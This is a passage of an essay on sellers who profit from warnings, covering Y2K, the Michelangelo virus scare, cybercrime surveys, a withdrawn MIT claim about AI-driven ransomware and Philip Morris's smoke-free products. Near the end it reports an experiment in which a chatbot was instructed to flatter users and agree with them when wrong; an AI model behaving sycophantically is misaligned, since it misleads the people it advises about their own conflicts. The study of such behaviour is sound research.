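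Three weeks before 1 January 2000, Ross Anderson (1999) reported a broader check in *The Millennium Bug*. Anderson, a computer security researcher, sat on the committee that oversaw preparations at Cambridge University, including its hospital departments, laboratories, colleges and offices. In July 1998 he had put the risk of serious national disruption at about 5%, and the chance of no measurable economic damage at 20%. The departments then listed and checked their systems. Most worked, and many of the others only needed their date reset. A few, including some door locks and laboratory counters, would fail and had no available fix, but staff could have worked around each fault. For example, a locksmith could replace a failed electronic lock with an ordinary one in half an hour.

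Anderson concluded that none of the bugs found would have seriously affected the university if it had ignored them until January. This slightly understates the danger, because manufacturers had already supplied repairs for the most expensive equipment, such as medical scanners. The finding is still unusually good evidence, because Anderson had nothing to sell and published before anyone knew the outcome. It suggests that the alarm was most exaggerated for small and medium-sized organisations, which could go back to paper for a while, and least exaggerated for large firms whose systems depended on one another.

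Others could have run such checks, but Anderson complained that organisations kept their findings secret and that suppliers answered questions with letters written by lawyers to promise nothing. The British agency responsible for medical devices declined to run a clearing house for information, so hundreds of hospitals wrote separately to the same manufacturers. He said journalists had given his warnings of 1997 and 1998 enormous coverage but found his later reassurance boring.

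Official forecasts became calmer. From September 1999 the Cooperation Center expected few serious disruptions, and in November Brown and Campbell predicted at most a brief effect on American growth. Anyone who still predicted collapse in December was contradicting the people with the most information.

### Profit and the fear of blame

Sellers certainly exaggerated. Thomas, who had been one of them, says so and blames, among others, suppliers and consultants who wanted business. Some manufacturers refused to certify equipment that they knew contained no clock, so that customers would have to replace it. Suppliers and consultants often recommended a new system over a repair because a new system earned them more.

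Anderson had seen computer companies do something similar in the 1970s and 1980s. To sell large customers a second mainframe as a backup, they sponsored research claiming that the average firm could not survive for long without its computers. In the early 1990s an IRA bomb at Bishopsgate in London wiped out the systems of hundreds of firms, and Anderson found no report that any of them had gone out of business. The bombing tested the sellers' claim more directly than the year 2000 could, because these firms actually lost their systems.

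Yet Quiggin, the leading critic of the spending, does not think that sellers caused the alarm. In his 2005 article, he writes that they "merely amplified and took advantage of" a concern that had already developed, and that they did not lobby extensively for government programmes. He was harsher in the blog post a year later, saying that self-interested consultants had done the most to drive the alarm, but he still thought this was only part of the explanation.

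Quiggin's main explanation is blame. A manager in 1998 who proposed waiting and repairing faults as they appeared would get a little credit for saving money if the new year passed quietly, but would be blamed if anything broke. A manager who recommended checking everything ran almost no risk, because a quiet new year would look like proof that the work had succeeded. American law made waiting riskier still. Quiggin thinks that anyone who suffered from a failure was virtually certain to win a lawsuit against an organisation that had knowingly skipped the repairs, while nobody expected to be sued for overspending. Goodwin reported in January 2000 that American businesses were threatening to sue their suppliers over wasted money, but Quiggin found no such litigation afterwards.

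Auditors added to the pressure. By 1997, Thomas says, most audit firms had warned clients that they could not approve the accounts without assurances about every critical system. A finance director who thought the danger was small still had to pay for the checks, so the amount spent is poor evidence of how many people believed the forecasts.

The wish to avoid blame also explains some exaggeration by people who had nothing to sell. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's preparations, still said after the date had passed that if work had stopped two years earlier, "the world as we knew it would end". He earned no money from repairs, but he had a programme to defend, as the Admiralty had a budget to defend in 1909.

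Fear of American-style lawsuits can hardly explain spending in Sweden, which the Cooperation Center found to be the highest after adjusting for the amount of technology. Sweden spent $318 for each telephone line, 60% more than the United States. This weakens Quiggin's argument that fear of lawsuits explains what he sees as a panic confined to English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily. Heavy dependence on computers might explain Sweden's spending, and so might forms of blame that do not involve a court.

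A seller with an alarming forecast also does better when the buyer would be blamed for ignoring it but not for believing it. Still, the bug is weaker evidence against sellers than its reputation suggests, because many people who spread the alarm would have had reason to even if nobody had been selling a remedy.

### Medical Manager and the fault in its own product

The computer industry created the year 2000 bug, and Thomas found it "particularly irritating" that some programmers earned very high salaries for correcting errors they had made themselves. Some firms even warned customers about their own software, then charged for the replacement. Most accounts describe the sellers as outsiders who offered to repair other people's mistakes, which was true of many consultants.

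Medical Manager Corporation, of Tampa, Florida, sold the most widely installed program in the United States for running a doctor's practice. Robert Courtney, a doctor in New Jersey, bought it in late 1996 for about $20,000. In 1998 he received a form letter saying that the software would not work in the year 2000, according to *Popular software maker settles Y2K lawsuit*. The company had released a version that would, Version 9, in November 1997. The upgrade cost between $5,000 and $10,000, and most practices would also have needed a new computer to run it.

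Courtney brought a class action in June 1998 on behalf of everyone who had bought an earlier version. Goldblatt (1998), in *New Jersey's First Y2K Class-Action Lawsuit*, reported the arguments on both sides. Harris Pogust, one of Courtney's lawyers, said Medical Manager had sold a defective product without disclosing its limits and was now treating the repair as "a windfall", when most software companies provided repairs free. Philip Sellinger, whose firm represented the company, said the case was about the wording of a contract and customers would find it hard to prove the company had implied that the software would remain usable for any particular length of time.

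More class actions followed in other states. While they were pending, the company announced that it would give Version 8 users a free patch by the end of the year. The plaintiffs continued to sue on behalf of customers who had already paid for Version 9, as Healthcare Innovation's *Industry Watch* reported, and alleged that the company had meant to profit by forcing people to upgrade. Medical Manager said the suit had no merit.

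The parties settled in December 1998, in what the company's president, John Kang, called "a win-win scenario". Owners of Versions 7 and 8 got the patch free, and the company got a release from further claims over the bug. Pogust estimated that between 2,000 and 4,000 practices had bought Version 9 in response to the letter. At the prices he gave, they had paid between $10 million and $40 million in total. Under the settlement, they would receive either cash or an additional piece of software.

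Nothing suggests that the letter exaggerated the fault. Without a repair, the old versions would have stopped handling dates correctly, and a doctor who ignored the warning would have been in trouble. But the letter may have misled customers about the remedy. Those who thought they had to buy a new version, and perhaps a new computer, needed only a patch. Customers could have found the fault themselves by changing the date on a computer, but they could not easily have known how little it would cost the company to fix. A combined seller can therefore overcharge while telling the truth about the danger, and AI companies that sell defences against misuse of their own models could do the same.

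The case also shows that a maker does not always lose by warning about its product. A new customer might have avoided software that would fail within two years. But existing customers had already spent up to $20,000 and kept their appointments and bills in the program, so many found it easier to buy the upgrade than to leave, and the warning created sales. It cost the company money only when customers sued. The company was not a racketeer in Tilly's sense, because the plaintiffs accused it of profiting from an old fault, not of creating one on purpose.

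Medical Manager was not the only company sued for charging for upgrades, which FindLaw's *Who is Getting Sued and Why?* identifies as a common theme of the lawsuits. Makers replied that customers were also paying for new features, and customers answered that they had never asked for any. In February 1998, a customer sued Symantec, which sold protection against computer viruses, alleging that older versions of Norton AntiVirus could not handle dates in 2000 and that users had to buy an upgrade. Symantec replied that the new version contained significant changes and that customers with maintenance agreements were entitled to it anyway.

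## The Michelangelo virus and the security industry's figures

In early 1992 newspapers and television programmes warned that a computer virus called Michelangelo would wipe the data from millions of personal computers on 6 March. Many of the estimates came from companies that sold antivirus software. These companies were protection sellers, because the virus was the work of an anonymous programmer and they sold protection from it. Their forecasts are easier to check than those about the year 2000, because researchers had already measured how common viruses were and all the damage would come on a single day.

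### A virus that waited for a date

Skulason (1992), in *Michelangelo*, explained that the virus spread on floppy disks. If someone started a computer with an infected disk in the drive, the virus copied itself to the hard disk and later to other floppies. It did nothing noticeable until someone started the machine on 6 March of any year, when it overwrote the hard disk. The owner then had to restore everything from backups. A researcher named the virus after the artist, who was born on that date, though Skulason thought its author had almost certainly chosen the day for another reason.

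Several companies had shipped the virus by accident. *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992), a day-by-day record of the news coverage, lists up to 500 computers from the manufacturer Leading Edge, about 900 disks from Da Vinci Systems and 839 copies of an Intel program. Intel stopped selling the program, and its shares fell 50 cents from $65.75, which dealers attributed to the news. The CERT Coordination Center, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University, advised everyone to test for the virus before 6 March but did not estimate how many machines had it.

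A single command removed the virus from the hard disk on computers with a recent version of the DOS operating system. Ross Greenberg, who had written an antivirus program, complained that the press did not want advice as dull as "Make a backup. Type FDISK /MBR. Go away."

### Five million infected computers

On 11 February Reuters reported that the virus was on five million computers worldwide. The figure came from John McAfee, who ran the antivirus company McAfee Associates and chaired a trade body, the Computer Virus Industry Association. Some other forecasters gave higher figures, and some gave lower ones.

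| Forecaster | Employer | Forecast of infected computers |
|---|---|---|
| John McAfee | McAfee Associates, antivirus software | 5 million worldwide |
| Tori Case | Central Point Software, antivirus software | Up to 5 million worldwide, 500,000 of them in the United States |
| Klaus Brunnstein | Hamburg University | 15% of PCs in Germany, 25% in the United States |
| Charles Rutstein | National Computer Security Association, which certified antivirus products for a fee | No more than 10,000 worldwide |

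The most alarming forecast was Brunnstein's, and he worked for a university. Rosenberger calculates that his American percentage alone meant about 15 million machines.

In the American Journalism Review article *The Little Virus That Didn't*, Smith reports that McAfee based his figure on a study that had found the virus on 15% of the computers at 600 sites. McAfee also said that reporters had ignored the lower end of his range: "I said, '50,000 to 5 million, take your pick,' and they did." By giving such a wide range, he was in effect admitting that nobody knew the number. But on 2 March he told a television audience that "there are over a million systems infected now".

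There was already good reason to doubt such numbers. *'Michelangelo' Scare Stirs Fears About Computer Viruses* (Burgess, 1992) reported that there were about 60 million computers of the vulnerable type. David Stang of the National Computer Security Association put the chance that a given computer at a large company had any virus at about one in 1,000. At that rate, 60,000 of the 60 million would have been infected, and Stang said Michelangelo accounted for only a tiny fraction of infections. Homes and universities may have had higher infection rates than large companies, but McAfee's figure for this one virus was more than 80 times what Stang's rate implied for all viruses together.

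Burgess also gives two examples of how easily a sample could mislead. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was finding one to three viruses a month on its 5,000 personal computers. At another federal agency, according to a security firm, about 70% of 300 computers had Michelangelo. Anyone who took the second agency as typical would have forecast 42 million infections.

### What happened on 6 March

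AT&T, which had about 250,000 personal computers, reported that the virus had erased data on two of them. An expert cited in USA Today's *Decisionline* (1992) said there had been only about 2,000 reports of damage worldwide by the end of the day, though a helpline in Johannesburg counted 1,350 damaged computers in South Africa. Smith writes that reporters who tried to trace the damage found only a few thousand affected machines. That total included 2,400 at a New Jersey college where only 400 computers had any virus, and few of those had Michelangelo.

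McAfee now estimated that the virus had struck 10,000 computers. He told Smith that he had counted the calls he received from victims and guessed they were 5% of the total, which implies about 500 calls.

McAfee said that damage was low partly because so many people had taken precautions. Many had, but precautions cannot explain the whole difference. If five million computers had the virus and 10,000 lost data, users would have had to protect 499 of every 500 infected machines, most of them within a few weeks.

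Researchers at IBM had better evidence, because they recorded infections as they occurred among several hundred thousand PCs. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports that discoveries of viruses reached a record level in the two weeks before 6 March, because people were looking for them. Even then, people found an older virus called Stoned about three times as often as Michelangelo. The researchers had estimated that ordinary hardware failures would destroy about as many disks on 6 March as the virus would. Their laboratory also developed antivirus technology, so IBM stood to gain from alarm, which makes its reassuring estimate more credible.

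Rutstein, who had forecast the outcome almost exactly, still thought the hype was justified if it saved "one critical machine at, say, a hospital". That possibility justifies telling people to run a cheap test, but not the figure of five million.

### Who gained from the alarm

A spokeswoman for Egghead, a large American software retailer, told Quittner that its antivirus sales had risen by 3,000% (*Software Hard Sell*, 1992). An executive at Norton said its sales had increased fivefold and that it could not make boxed copies fast enough. Symantec, which sold the Norton programs, also gave away a tool that removed only Michelangelo, and said over 250,000 people had obtained it. Quittner reports that such giveaways helped sell the full packages.

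McAfee insisted that he had not profited. He distributed his software as shareware, which people could copy freely and were trusted to pay for later, and he said that non-paying users had swamped his staff with calls. His claim may well have been true in March, since only about 10% of shareware users paid. But large companies paid between $3,250 and $20,000 for a licence, and venture capitalists had recently put $10 million into the firm, which they hoped to take public. It sold shares later that year and raised $42 million, according to Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us* (2012). A seller can therefore lose money during a scare and still gain later from the publicity.

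Other sellers played down the danger. Peter Tippett, chairman of the antivirus company Certus, said people were more likely to spill coffee on their keyboards than to catch Michelangelo. Skulason, whose F-Prot competed with McAfee's software, had described the virus without guessing how many computers it had infected worldwide. Reporters who wanted a dramatic figure could find one among several competing companies, so the public heard from the most alarmed seller rather than a typical one.

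Reporters also had trouble checking what they heard. A USA Today reporter asked McAfee and Rutstein for a working sample of the virus, and both refused. McAfee compared the request to asking for a biological virus to play with. That was a sensible reason to refuse, but he was also reluctant to name companies the virus had hit. The trade association he had founded depended on his firm for much of its information, and he told Quittner that "McAfee Associates has all the numbers."

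### How a share of companies became a share of computers

Sellers were not the source of every exaggerated figure. In 1991 the market research firm Dataquest surveyed about 600 North American companies, which together had more than 600,000 PCs. It found that 63% of the companies had detected a virus on at least one machine. The New York Times then reported that 63% of 600,000 *users* had experienced a virus.

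Kephart and White, in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, calculated that such articles made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was. A large company will almost certainly have had a virus somewhere, even if very few of its machines ever catch one. From Dataquest's figures for 1990, they derived a rate of 0.42 infections from outside per 1,000 PCs in a year. At that rate, a company with 100 PCs had a 4% chance of at least one infection in a year, and a company with 10,000 PCs had a 98.5% chance, although each computer was in no greater danger.

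The growth forecasts were also unreliable. If the IBM researchers had used only their own data from the first three quarters of 1990, they would have concluded that infections were doubling every 4.7 months and predicted a ninefold increase by the end of 1991. The number actually rose by a factor of 2.5.

### How one answer can add ten billion dollars

The money lost to computer crime is also hard to estimate, because a few victims lose far more than the rest. Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* why ordinary surveys measure such losses badly. Both worked at Microsoft, which sells software that criminals attack.

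Suppose researchers estimate losses in a country of 200 million adults by surveying 1,000 of them, so that each answer stands for 200,000 people. If 980 report no loss, 19 report losing $200 each, and one reports losing $50,000, the reported losses add up to $53,800 and the national estimate is $10.76 billion. The $50,000 answer accounts for $10 billion of that, or 93%. If that person had really lost $5,000 and someone typed an extra zero, the correct estimate would have been $1.76 billion.

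A larger sample helps less than one might expect. The survey in this example has only 20 victims among its 1,000 respondents, and its total depends almost entirely on one of them. If it had missed that person, its estimate of national losses would have been only $760 million, so an honest survey can also come out too low. Reporting errors tend more towards overestimates, because nobody can report a loss below zero, but there is no limit to how much a person can overstate one.

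Florêncio and Herley find this problem in a survey by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency with no security products to sell. In 2006 the FTC asked about 5,000 people about identity theft and discarded two answers as unreliable. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it. Many commercial surveys gave readers too little detail to spot such a problem. Florêncio and Herley recommend ignoring any survey that does not publish the median loss (the loss of the middle victim) alongside the average. In the example above, the median victim lost $200 and the average victim $2,690.

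As a result, estimates of worldwide or national losses from cybercrime published within about two years of each other ranged from $560 million to $1 trillion. The head of security at AT&T gave the Senate the highest figure. The lowest came from an employee of Cisco, which sold network security equipment, so again not every seller gave a high estimate.

When honest estimates vary this much, a security company can exaggerate without inventing anything. It can commission a survey and publicise the result if it is alarming, or repeat the highest figure in circulation. Victims often don't disclose attacks, so outsiders have few independent counts they can use to correct the company's figures. The IBM researchers could make such corrections because they had access to a large group of computers whose users all reported infections to a central office.

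### The argument over cybersecurity policy

By 2011 governments as well as computer owners were buying protection. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, a George Mason University working paper, Brito and Watkins (2011) objected to Washington's "alarmist rhetoric" about cyberattacks. They applied Thrall and Cramer's definition of threat inflation and compared the warnings with the case for invading Iraq and with the 1950s belief that the Soviet Union had more bombers than the United States. They also warned of a "cyber-industrial complex" (a phrase quoted by Wolraich) whose members might create demand for security products as well as supply them.

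Their main complaint was that officials had offered no clear evidence, which the public could verify, of a serious threat. This is a weaker claim than saying there was no threat. A government may have good evidence that it cannot publish, as McKenna may have had in 1909, but then citizens cannot tell a justified warning from an inflated one.

*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, called Brito and Watkins's conclusions incorrect. Later events gave their critics stronger examples. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. In May 2021 another such attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut a major American fuel pipeline for several days.

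These attacks do not show that every warning made in 2011 was right, but they are evidence against the view that contractors invented the whole threat. Someone who decided to ignore the security industry because of the Michelangelo scare would have been badly prepared for WannaCry.

### A withdrawn claim about AI and ransomware

WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two at Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk. The paper urged executives to adopt AI to manage that risk, so it was closer to a protection seller's warning than to an AI developer's warning about its own model's hacking ability.

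The paper reached its 80% figure by counting every attack by groups that it said used AI. It listed eight such groups, including LockBit with 815 attacks and RansomHub with 548. The eight accounted for 2,272 of the 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.8%. Even if all eight had used AI at some point, this would not show that they used it in each attack, let alone that AI drove the attack.

The paper's analysis attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but its summary made the stronger claim that AI "drives" them. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic rested on real-world data.

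Security researchers objected to the paper at the end of October. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that the paper cited advisories from the American government's cybersecurity agency as evidence, but none of them mentioned AI. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Kevin Beaumont, who responds to ransomware attacks for a living, as saying that investigators kept finding familiar causes such as stolen passwords and devices without security updates. The paper even presented WannaCry as an AI-powered attack, although that program spread through an ordinary flaw in Windows.

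MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October and said a revised version was on the way, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. The withdrawal discredits one statistic about 2023 and 2024, but it is little evidence of what attackers can do with the far stronger models of 2026. The claim had circulated for more than six months with a university's name on it before MIT removed it. Once specialists looked, they could check it quickly because the paper named the groups it had counted and cited public documents. McAfee, by contrast, had given reporters neither the names of the affected companies nor a sample of the virus.

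## Philip Morris and the sale of a safer substitute

Philip Morris tells smokers that cigarettes cause fatal diseases, and it sells them other nicotine products to use instead. This warning is true, unlike the forecasts about Michelangelo. The company also profits from the warning, and it still gets most of its revenue from cigarettes.

Two separate companies use the name Philip Morris. Philip Morris USA, a subsidiary of Altria, sells Marlboro in the United States and stood to gain from regulation. Philip Morris International sells Marlboro abroad and stood to gain from selling a substitute it makes, IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it. Altria owned both companies until March 2008.

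### Four decades of denial

The public learned about the danger from doctors and governments. In 1957 a study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute concluded "beyond a reasonable doubt" that smoking was helping to cause the rise in lung cancer, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The Surgeon General, the American government's chief spokesman on public health, reported the link in 1964, and a year later Congress passed a law requiring a warning on every pack. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, argue that even this law helped the manufacturers. The label gave them a defence in court against sick smokers, and the law also stopped states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising.

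According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris's internal documents, cigarette companies routinely denied through the 1980s that nicotine was addictive. A memo from their trade body explained that they could not defend smoking in court as a free choice if the smoker was an addict. In 1997 Philip Morris conceded to a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". The next year it and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, and its leaders came to think that admitting smoking was addictive would help the company.

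Philip Morris admitted in stages that smoking causes disease. In 1999 its website cited an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that it does but, as CBS News reported in *Philip Morris Smoke Defectors*, did not say that the company agreed. In October 2000 the company accepted the evidence outright, and that month a Philip Morris executive told the World Health Organization that smoking causes lung cancer. Myers (2000), in *Regarding Philip Morris' Extraordinary Cynicism in Denying Responsibility*, complained that the executive had still refused to accept any responsibility for the deaths.

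This record supports the objection that a company loses by warning about its own product. For about 40 years, cigarette companies had a great deal to lose if customers believed smoking was dangerous, and they understated the danger. By the time Philip Morris admitted it, the public already knew almost everything the company had to say about smoking. The admission still weakened the company's position in court, because lawyers suing it could now quote its website against it, as The Christian Science Monitor's *A cigarettemaker's admission* pointed out.

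Lawsuits and lost public trust are a better explanation for the admission than profits from a substitute. Those profits can hardly explain it, because smoke-free products (those that do not burn tobacco) made up only 2.7% of Philip Morris International's revenue as late as 2016, according to *Smoke-Free Transition*, a website that compiles the company's published figures.

### The "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

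In June 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. Glantz and colleagues use Philip Morris's internal documents to show that the company had been planning for such a law for more than a decade. In public, it said it wanted national manufacturing standards and fairer competition with sellers of counterfeit cigarettes (Convenience Store News, *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures*). An Altria lawyer also said that supporting the law would strengthen Philip Morris USA's reputation as the country's most responsible cigarette manufacturer (Convenience Store News, *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*).

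Its competitors suspected another motive, protecting its market share. Philip Morris sold 50.4% of American cigarettes in the last quarter of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*, and the law made that share harder to take away. Companies could keep selling any product that had been on the market in February 2007, including Marlboro, but they generally had to satisfy the FDA before selling a new one. The law also restricted advertising, which small brands need more than well-known ones.

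R.J. Reynolds, which makes Camel, called the measure the most anti-competitive bill in decades. Oneindia (2007) reported that opponents of an earlier version had nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", and quoted an analyst who said Reynolds did not want to be "stuck at 10 per cent market share with Camel". After the law passed, Reynolds, Lorillard and four other companies sued the government over it. Philip Morris is not among the plaintiffs listed in the government's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2009).

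These competitors had a stake in the bill too, and the exemption for existing products protected Camel as well as Marlboro. But some people who didn't sell cigarettes agreed with them. Joel Nitzkin, who led tobacco work for an association of public health physicians, called the bill "a big gift to Philip Morris" in an article by Landman on the watchdog site PRWatch. Glantz and colleagues think that even a perfect public health law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market and the company led it.

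They also suspect it wanted protection from lawsuits. In 1998 its lawyers had proposed that the government research the inherent risks of smoking and keep consumers informed about them. If a smoker later fell ill, the company could say warning people had been the government's job.

Philip Morris could therefore gain from the law in several ways without exaggerating the danger. Its advantage over its rivals was what Tilly called protection rent. Yet smoking was as deadly as the law's supporters said, and Glantz and colleagues themselves count larger warnings and limits on marketing to young people among the law's strengths. Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them, may likewise be right about the motive even if the danger is real.

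### Selling the substitute and the cigarette

Nitzkin also objected that the law would obstruct newer products that might do less harm. Philip Morris International now depends on such products for its growth. In 2016 it announced the goal of a smoke-free world, as Edwards and Hoek (2026) recount in *PMI’s 2025 results for cigarette shipments debunk ‘smoke-free world’ rhetoric*. Its cigarette business was already shrinking. *Identifying misleading corporate narratives* cites market research showing that cigarettes became less profitable worldwide from 2008 and that sales volumes fell by 20% over the next decade.

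Philip Morris now warns people about cigarettes to sell substitutes for them. One of its campaigns used the slogan "Unsmoke Your World", according to the University of Bath's *Smoke and Mirrors*. In the United States it sells ZYN, a nicotine pouch placed under the lip. In July 2026 the FDA allowed 20 ZYN products to carry the claim that using ZYN instead of cigarettes lowers a smoker's risk of lung cancer, heart disease, stroke and three other diseases (Weaver 2026, *FDA authorizes 20 ZYN nicotine pouches to be marketed with modified risk*). An advertisement for ZYN is therefore also a warning about cigarettes, because the claim compares the two.

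Philip Morris International sells no cigarettes in the United States, where Altria owns Marlboro. There it is a protection seller, warning about other companies' products. In Italy and Indonesia, where it sells both cigarettes and smoke-free products, it is a combined seller. The health risks of smoking are the same in all three countries, so the company's role does not affect whether its warning is true.

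Smoke-free products brought Philip Morris International $16.9 billion in 2025, or 41.5% of its revenue, according to Tobacco Reporter's *PMI Releases Value Report 2025, Sets Value Plan 2030+*. They are slightly more profitable than cigarettes. In the first half of 2026, the company's international business kept 70% of its smoke-free revenue after production costs, compared with 67.7% for cigarettes and other burned tobacco, according to its *2026 Second-Quarter Conference Call*. The company therefore loses little when one of its own smokers switches to IQOS and gains when a rival's smoker does, but it loses money when one of its own smokers gives up nicotine.

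The company's cigarette sales have declined slowly. In 2020 it said that it aspired to sell no more than 550 billion cigarettes a year by 2025, a target that researchers thought too easy but still expected it to miss, according to the University of Bath's *Cigarette shipment data casts doubts on tobacco industry claims of transformation*. *Smoke-Free Transition* reports 2025 sales of 607 billion cigarettes, about 10% above the target, and 151 billion sticks for IQOS. The company expects cigarette volumes to fall by another 2% to 3% in 2026, which would leave them at about 590 billion.

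In the second quarter of 2026, cigarette shipments rose by 1.1%. The company attributed this partly to countries where smoke-free products are illegal or barely sold, which is a fair defence of its sales there. It also raised prices. In the third quarter, sales of burned tobacco grew by 6.4% and smoke-free sales by 4.1%, according to Insider Monkey's *Philip Morris (PM) Passed 40% Smoke-Free Revenue, but Cigarettes Did the Growing*. Smoke-free products had grown much faster earlier in the year, however. The finance chief told investors in July that the company uses its "leadership in cigarettes" to help smokers switch. Critics such as Edwards and Hoek doubt that a company selling this many cigarettes is transforming itself at all.

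The evidence for the substitute is weaker than the evidence against cigarettes. The FDA's decision on ZYN concerned pouches, not heated tobacco. In July 2026 the company was still waiting for the FDA's permission to launch its newer IQOS model in the United States. Cochrane's *Do heated tobacco products help people quit smoking*, which presents an independent review of the trials published in 2022, reports that people who switched to heated tobacco took in fewer harmful chemicals than people who kept smoking. But tobacco companies had paid for all the safety trials, and none of the trials measured whether heated tobacco helped people stop smoking. Three of the reviewers, Tattan-Birch, Brown and Hartmann-Boyce, wrote that they needed more evidence to be sure how heated tobacco affects health.

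A combined seller of this kind does not need to exaggerate the danger, because cigarettes are frightening enough. It has a stronger motive to overstate how safe its remedy is, or to leave out a cheaper remedy, as in the Medical Manager case. For a smoker the cheaper remedy is to quit, which earns tobacco companies nothing.

### When a warning raises sales

Philip Morris International profits from warning about one product because it sells another. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, ran four studies in Israel and found that a warning could also help sell the product it described, provided that some time passed.

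In their first study, 71 smokers saw an advertisement for a cigarette brand that was new to them. Half saw a version that also warned of the risks of smoking. The researchers then offered everyone packs at $2 each and told half of each group that delivery would take at most 24 hours and the other half that it would take three months. Nobody received cigarettes. In the second study, 74 women could order an artificial sweetener, some right after seeing the advertisement and others only two weeks later. In the fourth, 76 men rated a hair-loss medicine on a scale of one to seven, either at once or two weeks later.

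| Product and measure | Timing | Average without warning | Average with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, packs ordered | Delivery within 24 hours | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Cigarettes, packs ordered | Delivery in three months | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Sweetener, packages ordered | Offer right after the advertisement | 5.50 | 0.33 |
| Sweetener, packages ordered | Offer two weeks later | 0.80 | 2.92 |
| Hair-loss medicine, rating | Right after the advertisement | 4.29 | 3.17 |
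| Hair-loss medicine, rating | Two weeks later | 3.35 | 4.94 |

Steinhart and colleagues attribute the reversal to how people think about distant things. Buyers think about details such as side effects when a purchase is close, but when it is far off, or when they saw the advertisement some time ago, they think in general terms and remember that the seller was honest. The study of hair-loss medicine supports this. Right after seeing the advertisement, men trusted it about equally with or without the warning, but two weeks later those who had seen the warning rated its trustworthiness 4.88 out of seven, compared with 3.35 among the others.

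The third study, of a medicine for erectile dysfunction, is weaker evidence because all 34 men saw a warning, so the researchers could not compare advertisements with and without one. They found only that men liked the product more, and worried less about side effects, when its launch was a year away.

The effect on cigarette orders looks large, a nearly sixfold increase, but the groups were tiny. About 18 people saw the warning and expected delivery in three months. They ordered an average of 5.16 packs, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the orders varied) of 7.38. Since nobody can order fewer than zero packs, so wide a spread means that a few people ordered a great many. One person ordering 20 extra packs would have raised the group's average by more than one pack. A few unusual answers can account for much of the total, as in the surveys of losses from cybercrime. The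 true average could be anywhere between 1.5 and 9 packs, by a rough calculation.

Several of the separate comparisons were also statistically borderline. If the warning had made no difference to orders for next-day delivery, a gap as large as the one between 3.00 and 0.75 would still have appeared about six times in 100. The reversal is better supported, because it appeared clearly in all three studies that could test for it. Researchers would need larger replications with real purchases to establish how much a warning can raise sales.

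### Labels on a flattering chatbot

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which tested warnings on an AI product. The researchers asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic, which means flattering people and agreeing with them even when they are wrong. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, not human, which had no detectable effect. A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with users when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

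Both explicit warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their willingness to use it again, by between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. The larger of the two effects on willingness was 0.15 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen warned user would be less willing to return than a randomly chosen unwarned user about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

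The warnings did not reliably reduce the influence of the chatbot's advice. People who saw them felt about as sure they were in the right, and were about as willing to apologise or make amends, as people who did not. A company that puts such a warning on its product may therefore lose a little goodwill without protecting its users much.

The drop in trust agrees with what Steinhart and colleagues found when people chose immediately. It cannot contradict their finding about delay, because Ibrahim and colleagues questioned people only right after the conversation.

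### Warnings about a product's power

Neither experiment tested the kind of warning critics of AI companies have in mind. The label described a defect, since a chatbot that flatters its users gives worse advice. A warning that a model could break into computer networks describes an ability. It carries a capability signal, the message that the product is powerful, and a customer who wants help finding flaws in software may take it as a recommendation.

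Steinhart and colleagues' explanation does not extend easily to AI companies' warnings. It requires buyers to treat the danger as a detail, separate from the reason they want the product. Emphysema is separate from the reason people buy cigarettes. But a powerful AI model is dangerous because of the same ability that attracts customers, so a buyer who forgets the details might remember the power, the threat or both.

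AI companies also issue many of their warnings voluntarily, which might make them seem more honest than a label required by law. Steinhart and colleagues tried and failed to test voluntary warnings in pilot studies because most participants did not believe a company would warn them by choice.

The harm also falls on different people. A smoker who believes the warning can avoid most of the risk by not smoking. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone gains almost no safety by cancelling a subscription, because the developer and its rivals will carry on. Even a fully convinced customer may therefore keep paying, and the company may lose less business than a cigarette maker would. Investors and legislators could still react badly to the warning, but neither experiment studied them.

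## The 2023 extinction statement and the call for licences

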